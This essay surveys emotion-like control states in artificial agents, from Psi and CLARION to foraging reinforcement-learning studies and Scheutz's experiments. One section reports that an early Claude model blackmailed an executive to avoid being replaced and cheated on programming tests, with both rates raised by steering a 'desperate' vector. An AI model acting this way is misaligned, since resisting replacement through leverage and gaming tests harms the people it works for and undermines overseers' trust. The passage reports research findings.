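The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner designed Psi as a theory of a whole mind. The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach developed it further, built software agents based on it under the name MicroPsi, and described it in his 2009 book *Principles of Synthetic Intelligence*. A Psi agent needs food, water, freedom from damage and contact with others. It also needs certainty (being able to predict events) and competence (being able to deal with them). When a need moves away from its target level, it creates a drive, and the drives together set a few parameters that affect most of what the agent does.

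| Parameter | What it changes | Effect of a high setting |
|---|---|---|
| Arousal | Speed and readiness to act | The agent acts sooner and deliberates less |
| Resolution level | Detail in perception, memory search and planning | The agent notices more and plans more carefully, but takes longer |
| Selection threshold | How easily another motive can take over | The agent stays with its current motive |

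Strong drives raise arousal, which lowers the resolution level, so an agent in trouble acts quickly on a rough picture of its situation. Another parameter sets how often the agent pauses to check its surroundings.

The selection threshold $\theta$ protects the motive that currently controls behaviour. A rival motive takes over only if

$$M_{\text{rival}} > M_{\text{current}} + \theta$$

where $M$ is the strength of a motive. Suppose an agent is walking to a lake with a thirst of 0.5 when its hunger reaches 0.6. With a threshold of 0.2, hunger would have to exceed 0.7, so the agent keeps walking. With a threshold of 0.05 it turns back for food. An agent with no threshold might waste its time walking between the lake and the food, because each sip or bite would make the other need the stronger one.

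In Psi, an emotion is a region in the space of possible settings. Anger arises when something blocks an important goal, and it combines high arousal, a low resolution level and a high selection threshold. An angry agent acts fast, overlooks alternatives and is hard to distract. Sadness combines low arousal with a higher resolution level. The settings vary continuously, so no exact point separates irritation from anger. The settings alone don't define every emotion. Jealousy, for example, also requires beliefs about particular people.

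These states last because their causes change slowly. An agent short of water stays short until it drinks, so its arousal can remain high even when nothing is happening around it. Its sense of competence reflects many past successes and failures, so a run of failures can change how it approaches an unrelated problem. Soar's mood, by contrast, lasts because of its averaging formula.

Dörner and Bach built a dedicated mechanism for global control, consisting of parameters and the rules that connect them to the drives. This mechanism allows anger to emerge from the design without a component of its own.

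### Affect programs in Velásquez's robots

In the late 1990s, Juan Velásquez at MIT gave each basic emotion its own mechanism. He drew on the psychological idea of an affect program, a package of responses that run together once something triggers it. His model had programs for anger, fear, distress, joy, disgust and surprise. Sensations, drives, memories and other emotions could all trigger them. The intensity of emotion $e$ at time $t$ followed this rule:

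$$I_e(t) = \chi\Big[\Psi\big(I_e(t-1)\big) + \sum_k L_k + \sum_l G_l\,I_l(t) - \sum_m H_m\,I_m(t)\Big]$$

$\Psi$ makes the previous intensity decay, and each $L_k$ is the contribution of one trigger. The $G$ terms add support from related emotions, the $H$ terms subtract the influence of opposing ones, and $\chi$ keeps the result within fixed limits.

The decay term makes an emotion outlast its cause. Suppose fear keeps 90% of its intensity at each step and affects behaviour while it is above 0.4. If a loud noise raises fear to 0.8 and then stops, fear stays above the threshold for another six steps. During that time it biases the robot towards avoidance and changes the robot's expression. Velásquez's robot could also associate an emotion with an object present when it arose, so that the object could trigger the same program later.

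An experimenter could remove fear from this robot and leave anger intact by holding its fear intensity at zero. But holding arousal constant in a Psi agent would change anger, fear and sadness together. A trained network might resemble either design, so researchers who look for a separate signal for each emotion could miss a global state that depends on a few shared quantities.

### Emotion as a joint outcome in CLARION

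CLARION, an architecture by the cognitive scientist Ron Sun, has four subsystems. One selects actions, another stores general knowledge, a motivational subsystem calculates drives, and a metacognitive subsystem chooses goals and adjusts how the others work. Each of the four combines explicit knowledge with implicit processing in neural networks. CLARION does not define emotions by a small set of parameters, as Psi does, or have a separate program for each emotion.

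CLARION calculates the strength of a drive roughly as

$$\text{strength} = \text{gain} \times \text{stimulus} \times \text{deficit} + \text{baseline}$$

If the gain is 1, the baseline is 0 and the food deficit is 0.8, a faint sign of food with a value of 0.25 produces a drive of 0.2. A meal in plain view, with a value of 1, produces a drive of 0.8. The agent's need is the same in both cases, but the opportunity is greater in the second.

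In a 2016 paper, Sun, Nicholas Wilson and Michael Lynch explained emotion as the collective result of these subsystems. When someone sits a difficult exam, for example, the motivational subsystem produces a strong drive to avoid failure. The metacognitive subsystem responds by shifting control from explicit reasoning towards implicit habits, and the person makes mistakes in calculations they can normally do. On this account, the person's anxiety is the combination of the drive, the shift in control and the altered performance.

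This account is close to Sloman's, because no component has the function of producing anxiety. It also makes a single clamp harder to interpret. Blocking the signal from the motivational subsystem to the metacognitive one might prevent the mistakes but leave the drive to avoid failure, and it would be unclear whether the agent was still anxious. An experimenter would have to record several parts of the system and see which changes depend on one another.

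### Tests for a learned counterpart

An internal state in a trained agent is a good candidate for a learned global control state of this kind if it passes four tests:

- a class of events sets it off, such as different kinds of threat, and not just one sight or sound
- it outlasts the event that caused it
- it alters several processes, such as exploration, planning and the choice between goals
- clamping it high produces these effects when the usual cause is absent, and clamping it low prevents them when the cause is present

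Passing the second test is weak evidence by itself, because memories also persist. After an agent meets a predator behind a rock, the experimenter could move the agent to unfamiliar ground and see whether it still sleeps less, stays closer to shelter or stops eating sooner. A memory of the rock alone would not explain those changes.

These tests overlap with the features that the neuroscientists David Anderson and Ralph Adolphs proposed in 2014 for recognising emotion states across species: persistence, generalisation, scalability and valence. Generalisation means that different events can produce the same state and that the state can affect behaviour in different situations. Scalability means that the state varies in strength, and valence is whether it is positive or negative. In later work, they also emphasised that an emotion coordinates many responses at once, as the third test requires.

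William Gibson and colleagues, including Anderson, looked for these features in fruit flies in 2015. They repeatedly passed a shadow over feeding flies. The flies moved faster and left the food, and they did not return immediately after the shadows stopped. More shadows produced a longer delay. The delay suggests persistence, its increase with the number of shadows suggests scalability, and leaving the food suggests negative valence.

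A learned control state need not have every feature on Anderson and Adolphs's list. A state of high alertness could reorganise an agent's processing without being good or bad for the agent, and a mode could switch fully on or off without varying in intensity. An agent could also show all four features in its behaviour when the experimenter has misidentified the internal cause, a problem that only the clamping test addresses.

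### Hungry foragers that crowd together

Chaturvedi, El-Gazzar and van Gerven (2025), in *Emergence of Internal State-Modulated Swarming in Multi-Agent Patch Foraging System*, clamped part of a learned controller in this way. They simulated circular foragers that move around a plane, use up stored food as they move, and collect more from patches that regrow. Each patch gives out a limited amount of food per step, split equally among the foragers on it. A forager senses what lies along nine rays in front of it, so it may miss a patch but see another forager near the patch. A neighbour can therefore be both a sign of food and a competitor for it.

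The controller is a recurrent network with 40 hidden units. Leaving aside the details of the inputs, each unit follows a rule of this form:

$$z_{t+1} = z_t + \frac{\Delta t}{\tau}\,\big(u_t - z_t\big)$$

The current inputs and the other units push this unit towards the value $u_t$, and $\tau$ determines how slowly it moves there. The network's outputs set the forager's speed and how sharply it turns.

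Chaturvedi and colleagues trained the controller by artificial evolution. In each of 2,000 generations, they put 300 variants in the same world, one per forager, and favoured those that ended with the most stored food. They wrote no rule about approaching or avoiding neighbours.

Chaturvedi and colleagues then put ten trained foragers in a world with no food. The foragers gathered, averaging about 17 units from their nearest neighbour. When the researchers disabled the foragers' ability to sense one another, the distance stayed at about 36 units. Foragers with less stored food gathered faster and more closely. This fits foraging theory's prediction that starving animals accept risks that well-fed ones avoid.

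To find out how the network represented stored food, Chaturvedi and colleagues placed one forager alone and fixed its stored food at 10, 20, 30 or 40. Of the 40 hidden units, most hardly changed, and only units 30 and 34 shifted steadily with the food level.

They then placed a motionless forager 50 units ahead of one that could move. In half the conditions they clamped the two units at 1.0, the value those units had taken when stored food was 10, although the forager had much more food stored. The table gives the time at which the average distance fell below 10 units, the width of a forager. Each average covers five runs of 10,000 steps.

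| Actual stored food | Arrival with the two units clamped | Arrival with the units free |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 86 | 1,411 |
| 25 | 507 | 3,192 |
| 30 | 627 | 8,476 |
| 35 | 709 | No arrival |

The network still received the true level of stored food as an input, so the earlier arrival shows that the hidden units influence the approach rather than only recording the food level. Even with the units clamped, foragers with more stored food arrived later, so the true level must also have influenced them in another way.

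The study leaves the other tests open. The network receives the level of stored food at every step, so the two units may simply track that level. To test persistence, an experimenter could starve a forager, refill its store immediately and check whether the units and the attraction to neighbours stay high. The clamping experiment also measured only one behaviour. Trained foragers sometimes circle one patch and wait for it to regrow, and sometimes travel between many patches. The case for a global state would be stronger if the same units also controlled that choice.

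The unit analysis comes from a single training run, and Chaturvedi and colleagues note that the size of the effect varies between runs. Clamping two unrelated units would also help show that the result depends on what these particular units represent. With those reservations, the experiment identifies a learned internal signal that works much like a hunger drive. The signal is narrower than Psi's arousal, and the researchers didn't set out to test for emotion.

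### Living with predators in ForageWorld

Fear might be easier to find in an agent that has predators. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) built ForageWorld, a simulated world on a 96-by-96 grid, of which the agent sees only a 9-by-11 area. The agent gets food from cows and water from lakes. Predators appear near food and chase the agent when they can see it. The agent also has to sleep, and it can't move while sleeping. It dies if its health reaches zero, and each episode has a new map.

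At each step the agent receives its current levels of health, food, water and energy. The reward also depends on them:

$$R = 0.1 \times \Big(1 + \sum_{i=1}^{4} \mathrm{sign}(x_i - 5)\Big)$$

Each $x_i$ is one of the four levels, and 5 is half the maximum. An agent receives 0.5 per step when all four levels are above 5. Under this formula, an agent with one level below 5 still receives 0.3, although Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe the reward as positive only when all four are above the threshold.

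The main agents had a recurrent layer of 512 units and trained for 3 billion steps. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also trained agents with a feedforward network, which keeps no information from one step to the next. The feedforward agents performed much worse than the recurrent ones, often became trapped in small loops and died sooner. The recurrent agents explored in widening loops and later returned directly to places where they had found food.

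The comparison shows that the task requires memory, but it is weak evidence of a lasting emotional state. An agent that sees only a small part of the map needs to remember where the lakes are, and that alone would give the recurrent agents an advantage.

The agents' choices also depended on past danger. Simmons-Edler and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 7,978 decisions about which food patch to revisit, pooled from five agents. Agents were less likely to return to patches where they had met more predators, and each one-unit rise in past encounters lowered the odds of choosing a patch by about 9% (coefficient −0.093). Recency and the number of cows seen at a patch had much larger effects. Agents preferred patches they had visited more recently, with the odds falling by about 45% for each one-unit decrease in recency (coefficient −0.598), and patches where they had seen more cows (coefficient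 0.531).

An agent could produce this pattern by recording which places are dangerous. A general state of fear would make the agent more careful at a patch where it had never met a predator, but the analysis doesn't test for that.

Another result comes closer to a global mode. Simmons-Edler and colleagues sorted the agents' movements into three patterns by how far they went and how sharply they turned. Short movements were common near food. Medium-range movements often occurred when predators were present, which may reflect escape or scanning for danger. The agents' food level, the presence of predators and uncertainty about their own position helped predict switches between patterns. But an agent that changes its movements while a predator is in view may only be reacting to it. To count as a global mode, the change would have to last after the predator had gone and affect more than movement.

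The researchers also trained linear decoders to read the agent's position from the network's hidden state. The decoders recovered where the agent had been 50 to 100 steps earlier and where it would be 50 to 100 steps later, relative to its starting point. Without an extra training objective that required the network to predict the agent's position, decoding fell to chance. Reward alone had not led the network to represent position in a form these decoders could read.

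Simmons-Edler and colleagues recorded the agent's hidden state along with its food, energy and distance from predators, so others could apply the same method to a lasting response to threat. The study didn't set out to test for emotion, and it didn't decode fear or hunger. A decoder would have to distinguish recent danger from safety when no predator was visible and the agent was in a part of the map it had not visited before. An experimenter could then clamp the signal and check whether doing so changed the agent's sleep, exploration and choice of food.

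### Designers supplied the drives

Both foraging studies have an important limitation as evidence that training produces global states unaided, because the designers built in the drives, though not the controller. They gave the agent a store of food, made its level fall over time and fed that level to the network. They also made keeping the level up count toward fitness in one study and toward the reward at every step in the other.

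The theory behind such rewards makes the division clear. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, build on a model by Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin in which each body variable $x_i$ has an ideal value $x_i^*$. The total drive measures how far the body is from all its ideal values:

$$d(x) = \Big(\sum_i |x_i^* - x_i|^n\Big)^{1/m}$$

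The exponents $n$ and $m$ determine how the separate deviations combine. The reward for an action is how much it reduces the drive, $d(x_t) - d(x_{t+1})$. Suppose food and water both have an ideal value of 1, and $n$ and $m$ are both 2. An agent with 0.4 food and 0.8 water has a drive of about 0.63. If it eats until its food reaches 0.7, the drive falls to 0.36 and the reward is 0.27.

In Keramati and Gutkin's version, an agent that reached its ideal state could stay there by doing nothing. Laurencon and colleagues made the body change continuously, so the agent has to keep eating and resting. Their agent learns how its body responds to its actions, but the designers still choose the body variables, the ideal values and the measure of discomfort.

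Animals don't choose their needs, so a learned response to a drive isn't artificial just because designers supplied the drive. But supplying the drive limits what the experiments can show about how such states originate. If a network receives a hunger reading that strongly affects its reward, some of its units will unsurprisingly come to track that reading. A stronger test would withhold the reading, so that hunger affected the network only through consequences such as slower movement. The network would then have to infer its hunger from experience and remember it.

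Suppose predators usually arrive several at a time, with long quiet periods between. An agent that has just escaped one would do well to stay watchful for a while, wherever it goes. Training would then favour a lasting state of alertness without a designer supplying body variables or a measure of fear.

### Emotion vectors in a language model

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) searched for representations of emotion in the company's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write 1,200 short stories in which a character felt that emotion. They recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the stories and averaged it for each emotion. They then subtracted the average across all emotions and removed patterns also common in neutral text. This gave them a vector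 for each emotion, a direction in the model's activity that they could measure or alter.

The vectors respond to the meaning of a situation as well as to emotional words. When a user reported taking a painkiller and feeling great, the "terrified" vector was more active if the dose was 8,000 milligrams than if it was 1,000. During a long programming task, the "desperate" vector became more active when the model noted how much of its text allowance it had used. Different events can therefore activate the same representation, as the first test requires.

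Sofroniew and colleagues steered the model by adding vectors to its activity, or subtracting them, while it worked. In one experiment, the model played an email assistant that learned it was about to be replaced and that the executive in charge was having an affair. Without steering, an early version of the model blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector at 5% of the usual strength of the model's activity raised the rate to 72%, and subtracting the "calm" vector at the same strength raised it to 66%. Subtracting "desperate" or adding "calm" reduced it to zero.

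They found similar effects in programming tasks whose tests the model could not pass honestly. As they moved from subtracting the "desperate" vector to adding it, the model's cheating rate rose from about 5% to about 70%. In one example, the steered model cheated without writing anything that sounded desperate, so its emotional language is a poor guide to whether the representation is affecting its choices.

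Adding a little anger increased blackmail, but adding a lot reduced it, because the model exposed the affair to the whole company and lost its leverage. Adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so the effect doesn't depend simply on whether an emotion is positive or negative.

The arrangement of the vectors partly resembles both Psi and Velásquez's robots. Each emotion has its own direction, which an experimenter can steer separately, but the vectors also vary mainly along two shared dimensions. These correspond roughly to valence and arousal, and they correlate with human ratings of the same words. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this surprising, since a simple analysis of the words might reveal a similar structure.

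The learned representations differ most from the designed states in persistence. A Psi agent's arousal is a state of the whole agent, whereas the model's representations mainly track the emotion relevant to the text it is processing or about to write. When a frightened user writes to a calm assistant, the fear representation is more active in one part of the conversation and the calm representation in another. The model has separate representations for the current speaker's emotion and the other speaker's, but Sofroniew and colleagues found none reserved for the assistant.

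They also trained a classifier to detect a character's emotion whether or not the character was showing it. It did well on their test dialogues, but the ordinary documents that activated it most had little emotional content, so they concluded that the classifier had probably learned peculiarities of its training examples. The model may have no continuously active emotional state and may instead draw on earlier text whenever an emotion becomes relevant.

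Looking back at earlier messages could still produce lasting effects. A person might stay angry all afternoon because of a continuing bodily state or because they keep remembering an insult, and the model's mechanism would be more like remembering the insult. An experimenter could steer the model only while it reads one message, then check whether its work on unrelated tasks changes. If the effect depends on looking back, removing the model's stored record of that message should end it.

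### Changed answers or changed processing?

In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) argue that these results fall short of emotion. In their view, emotions involve interpreting a situation and then reorganising processing. Fear, for example, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act. They accept that Claude interprets situations in a somewhat similar way, but say that its representations only influence what it writes, like any other feature of the text. The model performs the same sequence of calculations for each piece of text, whatever emotion it represents.

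Part of this objection is too strong. A fixed sequence of calculations can still give different weight to different information, and a model can write more or less reasoning before it acts. The steering experiments mostly measured the result of that reasoning, and they leave open whether attention narrowed or decisions became faster.

"Desperate" affects both blackmail and cheating, but this doesn't establish that it alters several processes. A single change, such as a greater willingness to break rules under pressure, could explain both effects. An experimenter could test this by measuring, in tasks where rule-breaking isn't an option, how long the steered model reasons, how many alternatives it considers and which parts of a message most affect its decision. Goldenberg and Gross likewise ask for evidence of changes in attention, speed, and the type and likelihood of responses.

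They also point out that the same human emotion produces variable patterns of brain activity, whereas Sofroniew and colleagues report one consistent vector per emotion. But averaging over 1,200 stories finds what the stories have in common and would hide much of the variation. A trained agent also doesn't have to match the human brain in this respect. If emotion depends on an agent's architecture, as Sloman held, either a consistent signal or a variable pattern could play the right causal role, depending on the agent.

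### Emotion copied from human text

A language model first learns by predicting text that people wrote. Predicting what a desperate character will do next is easier for a model that represents desperation, so the model may have acquired these representations as knowledge about people. Sofroniew and colleagues think this is largely what happened. The vectors apply to any character, and they are active in similar circumstances before and after the model is trained to be an assistant. However, that training increased "brooding" and "reflective" activity and reduced "playful" and "enthusiastic" activity.

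They answer the objection that this is just character simulation by arguing that the model does its work by playing the assistant. If representing the assistant as desperate makes the model cheat, the representation matters whatever its source. The steering results support this reply.

But the reply doesn't show that an agent would develop such states because they help it control its own behaviour. The model may cheat when "desperate" is active because desperate people in stories break rules, not because desperation helped it in training. Luo Lab's *how emotions affect llms* likewise calls it debatable whether a language model's emotional computations can teach us about those of biological brains.

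Training by reward could add a function to a representation learned from human writing. To test this, an experimenter could take a model trained only on text and use reward to train copies of it on long programming tasks, some with a strict time limit and some without. If the "desperate" vector came to make only the time-limited copies drop hopeless approaches sooner, and removing it made them waste time again, reward would have given the representation a role in controlling behavior. If the vector's effects stayed the same in both groups, the model would more likely be following the pattern it had learned from human writing.

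## Whether a dedicated emotion mechanism improves an agent

If training doesn't give an agent a useful control state, a designer can add one by hand. Experimenters test whether it helps by comparing agents with and without it on the same task, and the result depends heavily on what the agents without it can do. Suppose a designer adds ten units that stay active after a threat. The agent may survive longer because the units work like fear, or only because it has more units or a memory that the other agent lacks. For a fair comparison, the designer gives the baseline agent the same information and capacity and tunes it just as carefully.

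In *How to Determine the Utility of Emotions*, Scheutz (2004) proposed a method for comparing agents with and without an emotion, which designers of emotional agents had rarely done. The experimenter first defines the emotion by what an architecture must contain to have it. The experimenter then runs both kinds of agent across many settings of the architecture and the environment, and compares how well they perform and how much processing they require.

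### Angry foragers

Scheutz demonstrated the method with simulated foragers that needed food and water and shared their world with hostile agents. The "angry" foragers had an extra controller that made them more likely to fight after they touched another agent. Scheutz gives this rule as an example of such a controller:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A\,(G_s S - G_d)$$

Here $A$ is the strength of the anger, $S$ is the signal from the sensor, $G_s$ is how strongly the signal affects anger, and $G_d$ is how fast anger fades. Suppose $G_s$ is 0.5 and $G_d$ is 0.2. While $S$ is 1, anger grows at a rate of 30% per unit of time. When contact ends, anger fades at a rate of 20% per unit and halves in about 3.5 units. Several collisions in quick succession therefore leave the forager more ready to fight than the same collisions spread over a long period.

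Scheutz varied how strongly water and other agents attracted the foragers, and averaged the number of survivors after 10,000 cycles over 40 runs. The angry foragers had the highest average at one combination of settings. He called their advantage there marginally significant and concluded that the capacity for anger helps survival. But the result (p < 0.09) did not meet his own significance threshold of 0.05. Choosing the best of many settings also tends to exaggerate an advantage.

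The baseline foragers lacked both the controller and its connections, so its record of recent collisions could not affect how readily they fought. Even a clear win for the angry foragers would not have shown whether they needed this particular controller or just some memory of recent collisions. A third group with an ordinary memory unit in the same place, free to develop any use for it, would help settle this.

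### Performance for its cost

An emotion mechanism might be worth having even if it never improves an agent's score, because it might reduce the computation the agent needs. Scheutz, in *Architectural Roles of Affect and How to Evaluate Them in Artificial Agents*, uses the example of two chess programs, one that searches many moves ahead and one that picks reasonable moves quickly, guided by states such as frustration. The first should win more games but use much more computation. He therefore divides an agent's performance by the computation it uses.

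If the searching program wins 20 games at a cost of 10 units and the emotional program wins 12 at a cost of 4, the emotional program does better, with 3 wins per unit against 2. If cheaper hardware cuts the cost of searching to 5 while the emotional program's cost stays at 4, the searching program does better, with 4 wins per unit. Such a result therefore holds only for a particular price of computation.

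Over about a decade, Scheutz and his colleagues compared foragers that had simple affective states with foragers that only reacted and foragers that planned routes. The simplest kinds of planning weren't worthwhile, especially once the researchers counted the resources used for processing. In 2004 Scheutz reported that emotional control also did much better than far more sophisticated planning in worlds with little structure, when the resources used for deliberation were counted. Most of these studies used one overall figure for resource use. Scheutz later recommended repeating them with separate figures for maintaining an architecture's parts, running its processes and carrying out operations such as starting or interrupting a process.

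In another set of experiments by Scheutz, agents without emotion outperformed emotional ones. When two foragers wanted the same food, the agents without emotion used a tally of their earlier wins and losses to decide who should have it. The emotional agents had fixed tendencies to avoid their own kind and attack others, and they did worse across the whole range of tendencies tested. This time the agents without emotion had the better memory, because fixed tendencies hold no record of past conflicts. The comparison is therefore evidence against fixed dispositions, but weaker evidence about emotional states that change with experience.

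Scheutz's own model of mood shows how close such a state can come to plain record-keeping. A robot keeps one number for positive affect, $P$, and one for negative affect, $N$, both between 0 and 1. Each failure raises $N$ by a fraction of its remaining distance from 1, each success does the same for $P$, and both decay over time. The robot then adjusts its estimate of what an action is worth:

$$u = (1 + P^2 - N^2)\,p\,b - c$$

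In this formula, $p$ is the robot's estimated chance of success, $b$ is the benefit and $c$ is the cost of trying. Suppose the robot is asking for directions in a noisy place and doesn't know that the noise is making its speech recognition fail. It assumes a 50% chance of success, a benefit of 10 and a cost of 2.5, so asking is worth 2.5 at first. If each failure moves $N$ 30% of the way to 1, and we ignore decay, the value falls to 2.05, 1.20, 0.34 and then −0.39, so the robot gives up after four failures.

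A robot without a mood could instead count its failures and, after $n$ of them, re-estimate its chance of success as $1/(n+2)$, a standard estimate for someone who starts with no idea of the odds. With the same benefit and cost, it would break even after two failures and stop after three. So a mood beats a fixed estimate here, but a simple count works just as well. The count also includes only failed requests for directions, whereas an unrelated failure, such as dropping a parcel, would make a robot with a mood more pessimistic about asking too. Scheutz accepts this limitation and calls such mechanisms a "better-than-nothing stand-in" for more accurate records.

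Affect can also help a group by carrying information between its members. Groups of foragers that displayed fear honestly and took account of one another's displays did significantly better in conflicts over food than groups that displayed none. Honest strategies did worse when agents could misrepresent what they were about to do. The benefit comes from communication, so it doesn't show that fear helps a lone agent.

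### An emotional circuit or a memory?

*The other half of the embodied mind* (Parisi, 2011) describes how Domenico Parisi and Giancarlo Petrosino compared evolved robots with and without an added "emotional circuit". Parisi separates choosing which need to meet from being able to meet it. A robot may rightly choose to eat but fail to find food, or find food easily but keep eating when it should flee. He proposes that emotion improves the choice by changing the strength of competing motives.

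In the first experiment, simulated two-wheeled robots had to eat while avoiding a predator that sometimes appeared. A layer of internal units connected each robot's sensors to its wheels. The researchers evolved the connection weights by letting the more successful robots reproduce, with random changes to the inherited weights. A second population also had emotional units, which received signals from the predator sensors and sent signals to the internal units or the wheels.

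Robots with an emotion circuit lived longer than robots without one. They stopped looking for food as soon as a predator appeared, while the others were slower to switch from eating to escape. Parisi reports the same advantage when the alternative to eating was drinking, mating, caring for offspring or resting after an injury.

Both populations had the same sensors, but only the emotional units responded above a set threshold and could stay active after the signal had stopped. Evolution set the threshold and how the activity persisted. The circuit therefore gave the robots extra capacity and a short-term memory, as well as a route from danger to action.

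Memory could matter a great deal for these robots because they sensed only what was in front of them. A robot that turns to flee may no longer detect the predator behind it. Without memory, it then has the same input as a robot in no danger and may turn back towards the food. A persistent unit can keep it moving away.

An experimenter could compare the emotional circuit with an equal number of general-purpose memory units that have the same threshold and persistence but receive signals from every sensor. If agents with either design lived equally long, the benefit would come from memory. If agents with the emotional circuit lived longer, its restricted connections probably helped, perhaps because evolution had fewer weights to set. Removing only the persistence from the original circuit would show how much of the advantage depends on it.

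### Letting a search choose the signals

In both sets of experiments, the researchers decided in advance what kind of mechanism to add. Sequeira, Melo and Paiva (2016), in *Emergence of Emotional Appraisal Signals in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, instead searched for any internal signals that would help a learner, then checked whether the most helpful ones resembled appraisals.

The agents hunted prey in small grid worlds and could perceive only part of what they needed to know. Each agent learned from an internal reward, a formula that could differ from the external reward for catching prey. This difference can help because an agent that has never caught prey gets no guidance from the external reward. Suppose one move leads to a square the agent has visited nine times and another leads to a new square. Neither move brings an external reward, but if the internal reward subtracts 0.1 for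 each earlier visit, the moves receive −0.9 and 0, and the agent learns to explore.

Sequeira and colleagues found their formulas by genetic programming, which treats a formula as something that can reproduce:

1. They started with a population of formulas built from ingredients such as the number of visits to a state, the learned value of an action and the perceived distance to an estimated goal.
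2. An agent learned from each formula in several environments, and its fitness was the total number of prey it caught.
3. The fittest agents survived, and the search altered the other formulas by random mutation or by exchanging parts between them.
4. When the search settled, the researchers analysed the formulas that had caught the most prey.

The search scored agents on prey and ignored their internal reward, so an agent couldn't score well just by finding an easy way to raise that reward. Five signals emerged, and the last column gives a common way to write each one in reinforcement learning.

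| Signal | What it measures | Usual form |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness | The external reward the agent expects from an action now | $\hat r(s,a)$ |
| Value | The long-term reward it expects from the action | $Q(s,a)$ |
| Advantage | How far the action falls short of the best one | $Q(s,a) - \max_b Q(s,b)$ |
| Predictability | How likely the action is to lead to a particular state | $\hat P(s' \mid s,a)$ |
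| Novelty, in reverse | How familiar the state is | Often a count of visits, $n(s)$ |

They then tested the signals in larger and more complex environments modelled on Pac-Man. There the internal reward was a weighted sum of the five:

$$r_{\text{int}} = \sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i\,\phi_i$$

Each $\phi_i$ is a signal and each $w_i$ is its weight. Sequeira and colleagues sampled many sets of weights and found that the signals guided learning better than the external reward alone in agents with the same limited perception. However, putting all the weight on the fitness signal nearly reproduces the external reward, so the best combination in a search that includes this option can hardly do worse than the external reward. Only the combination's performance in fresh runs is a fair measure of the gain.

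To test whether the signals resembled emotion, the researchers compared them with five dimensions from appraisal theory: novelty, intrinsic pleasantness, relevance to motives, power to cope, and social considerations. They concluded that the signals have properties related to the way people and animals evaluate events. This is more informative than a resemblance built in by design, as when Sequeira, Melo and Paiva (2014) based reward features on four appraisal dimensions. But the conclusion still depends on what went into the search and how the researchers interpreted the resulting signals.

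The search could combine and discard ingredients but could not invent new kinds. It could derive a measure of novelty from visit counts, and value and advantage from action values. It could not have found blame, because no ingredient represented another agent's intentions. None of the five signals has an obvious social meaning. The result shows that some of the appraisal-like quantities available to the search were useful.

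It is harder to check what the resemblance means, because appraisal dimensions are broad. Almost any statistic that a learning agent keeps concerns how good, likely or familiar something is, so a random selection of signals might look just as much like appraisal. One could give psychologists a list of surviving and discarded signals, without saying which was which, and ask them to match each to an appraisal dimension. If they matched the discarded signals as often as the surviving ones, the resemblance would tell us little about which signals are useful.

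Scheutz's evolutionary experiments have a similar limitation. In *Affect and Agent Control* (2001), he and Sloman gave foragers competing for resources feedback circuits connected to internal sensors for energy and water, and let mutation change how the circuits' output affected movement. In every evolutionary run, the output came to strengthen the pull of food or water as the agent's need grew. The agents evolved to use the circuits well, but the researchers had supplied the circuits and the sensors, much as the designers of the later foraging studies supplied a reading of stored food.

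The evidence that anger evolves is also mixed. In the abstract of *The Evolution of Simple Affective States in Multi-Agent Environments*, Scheutz lists fear and anger among the states he considers very likely to evolve in certain environments. But in his later summary of the same work, he reports that fear-like states were likely to evolve and anger-like states were not.

### A field without shared tests

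Researchers had been adding emotion to reinforcement learners for nearly 20 years when Thomas Moerland, Joost Broekens and Catholijn Jonker surveyed 52 papers in *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots*. The survey classifies each model by what produces the emotion, what form it takes and what it affects. The main sources are bodily needs and appraisals. The emotions may be separate categories, such as fear and joy, or positions on scales such as valence and arousal. Some models use emotions to improve learning, and others use them to show people what a robot is doing.

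Moerland and his colleagues found no existing framework that connected models of emotion in reinforcement learners, which fell between machine learning and the study of emotion. They also stressed that the emotion in such a model need not be learned. In this literature, designers usually define it from quantities such as value and the predicted effects of actions. A working model of this kind is therefore evidence of what a designer can add to a learner, but it doesn't establish what the learner would have developed on its own.

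In his own paper on the subject, Broekens wrote that the field lacked common tests. Researchers kept inventing similar tasks under different names without replicating one another's results, and small differences between tasks could change the outcome considerably. Some papers had reported that agents with emotion signals learned faster or adapted better on particular tasks, but it was hard to know how far these findings generalised. He proposed a public set of benchmark tasks and a shared simulator, so that researchers would not mistake differences in programming for differences in emotion.

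The choice of measure can also hide a benefit. Most studies compared average or final performance, but fear in animals acts immediately, by making them flee or freeze. Broekens points out that freezing gives an animal time to take in information. If the world changes only when the agent acts, freezing gains nothing, so a fear response that is useful elsewhere would look worthless. Testing for the benefit would require a world with other moving agents and a measure of how well the agent does just after a threat appears.

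### Appraisals as inputs and as rewards

Hari Prasad's recent study, *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, includes several controls that earlier work lacked. Prasad gave agents six appraisal signals, including certainty, novelty and coping potential, and ran 1,375 configurations. He aimed to make agents behave as if they had disorders such as anxiety or addiction, but the controls also show what appraisals add to a healthy agent.

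The agents used PPO, a common method that trains one network to choose actions and another, the critic, to estimate value. Only the critic received the appraisals. In one control, the appraisals had no other effect. Other controls replaced them with random numbers or a standard curiosity reward, or left them out. Each version ran ten times from different random starting points.

In one task, the agents could head for a valuable goal along a corridor lined with lava or for a safe goal worth 15% as much. Agents with appraisals and plain PPO agents both reached a goal every time, but those with appraisals chose the valuable one in 53% of cases, compared with 73% for plain PPO. If the valuable goal is worth 1, the average reward per attempt was about 0.60 with appraisals and 0.77 without. Prasad treats the two as equivalent, and with ten runs each the difference may be chance, but there is no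 sign that appraisals helped. Because plain PPO always reached a goal, appraisals could not have raised the success rate on this task.

Appraisals had a much larger effect when Prasad put them into the reward. For anxiety, he subtracted a penalty whenever coping potential was low, which meant that the agent could see threats:

$$r' = r - w\,(1 - \zeta_{CP})$$

Here $\zeta_{CP}$ is coping potential and $w$ is the size of the penalty. As $w$ rose through four levels, the share of choices for the valuable goal fell from 43% to 20%, 10% and zero. The agents still solved the task but kept to the safe side.

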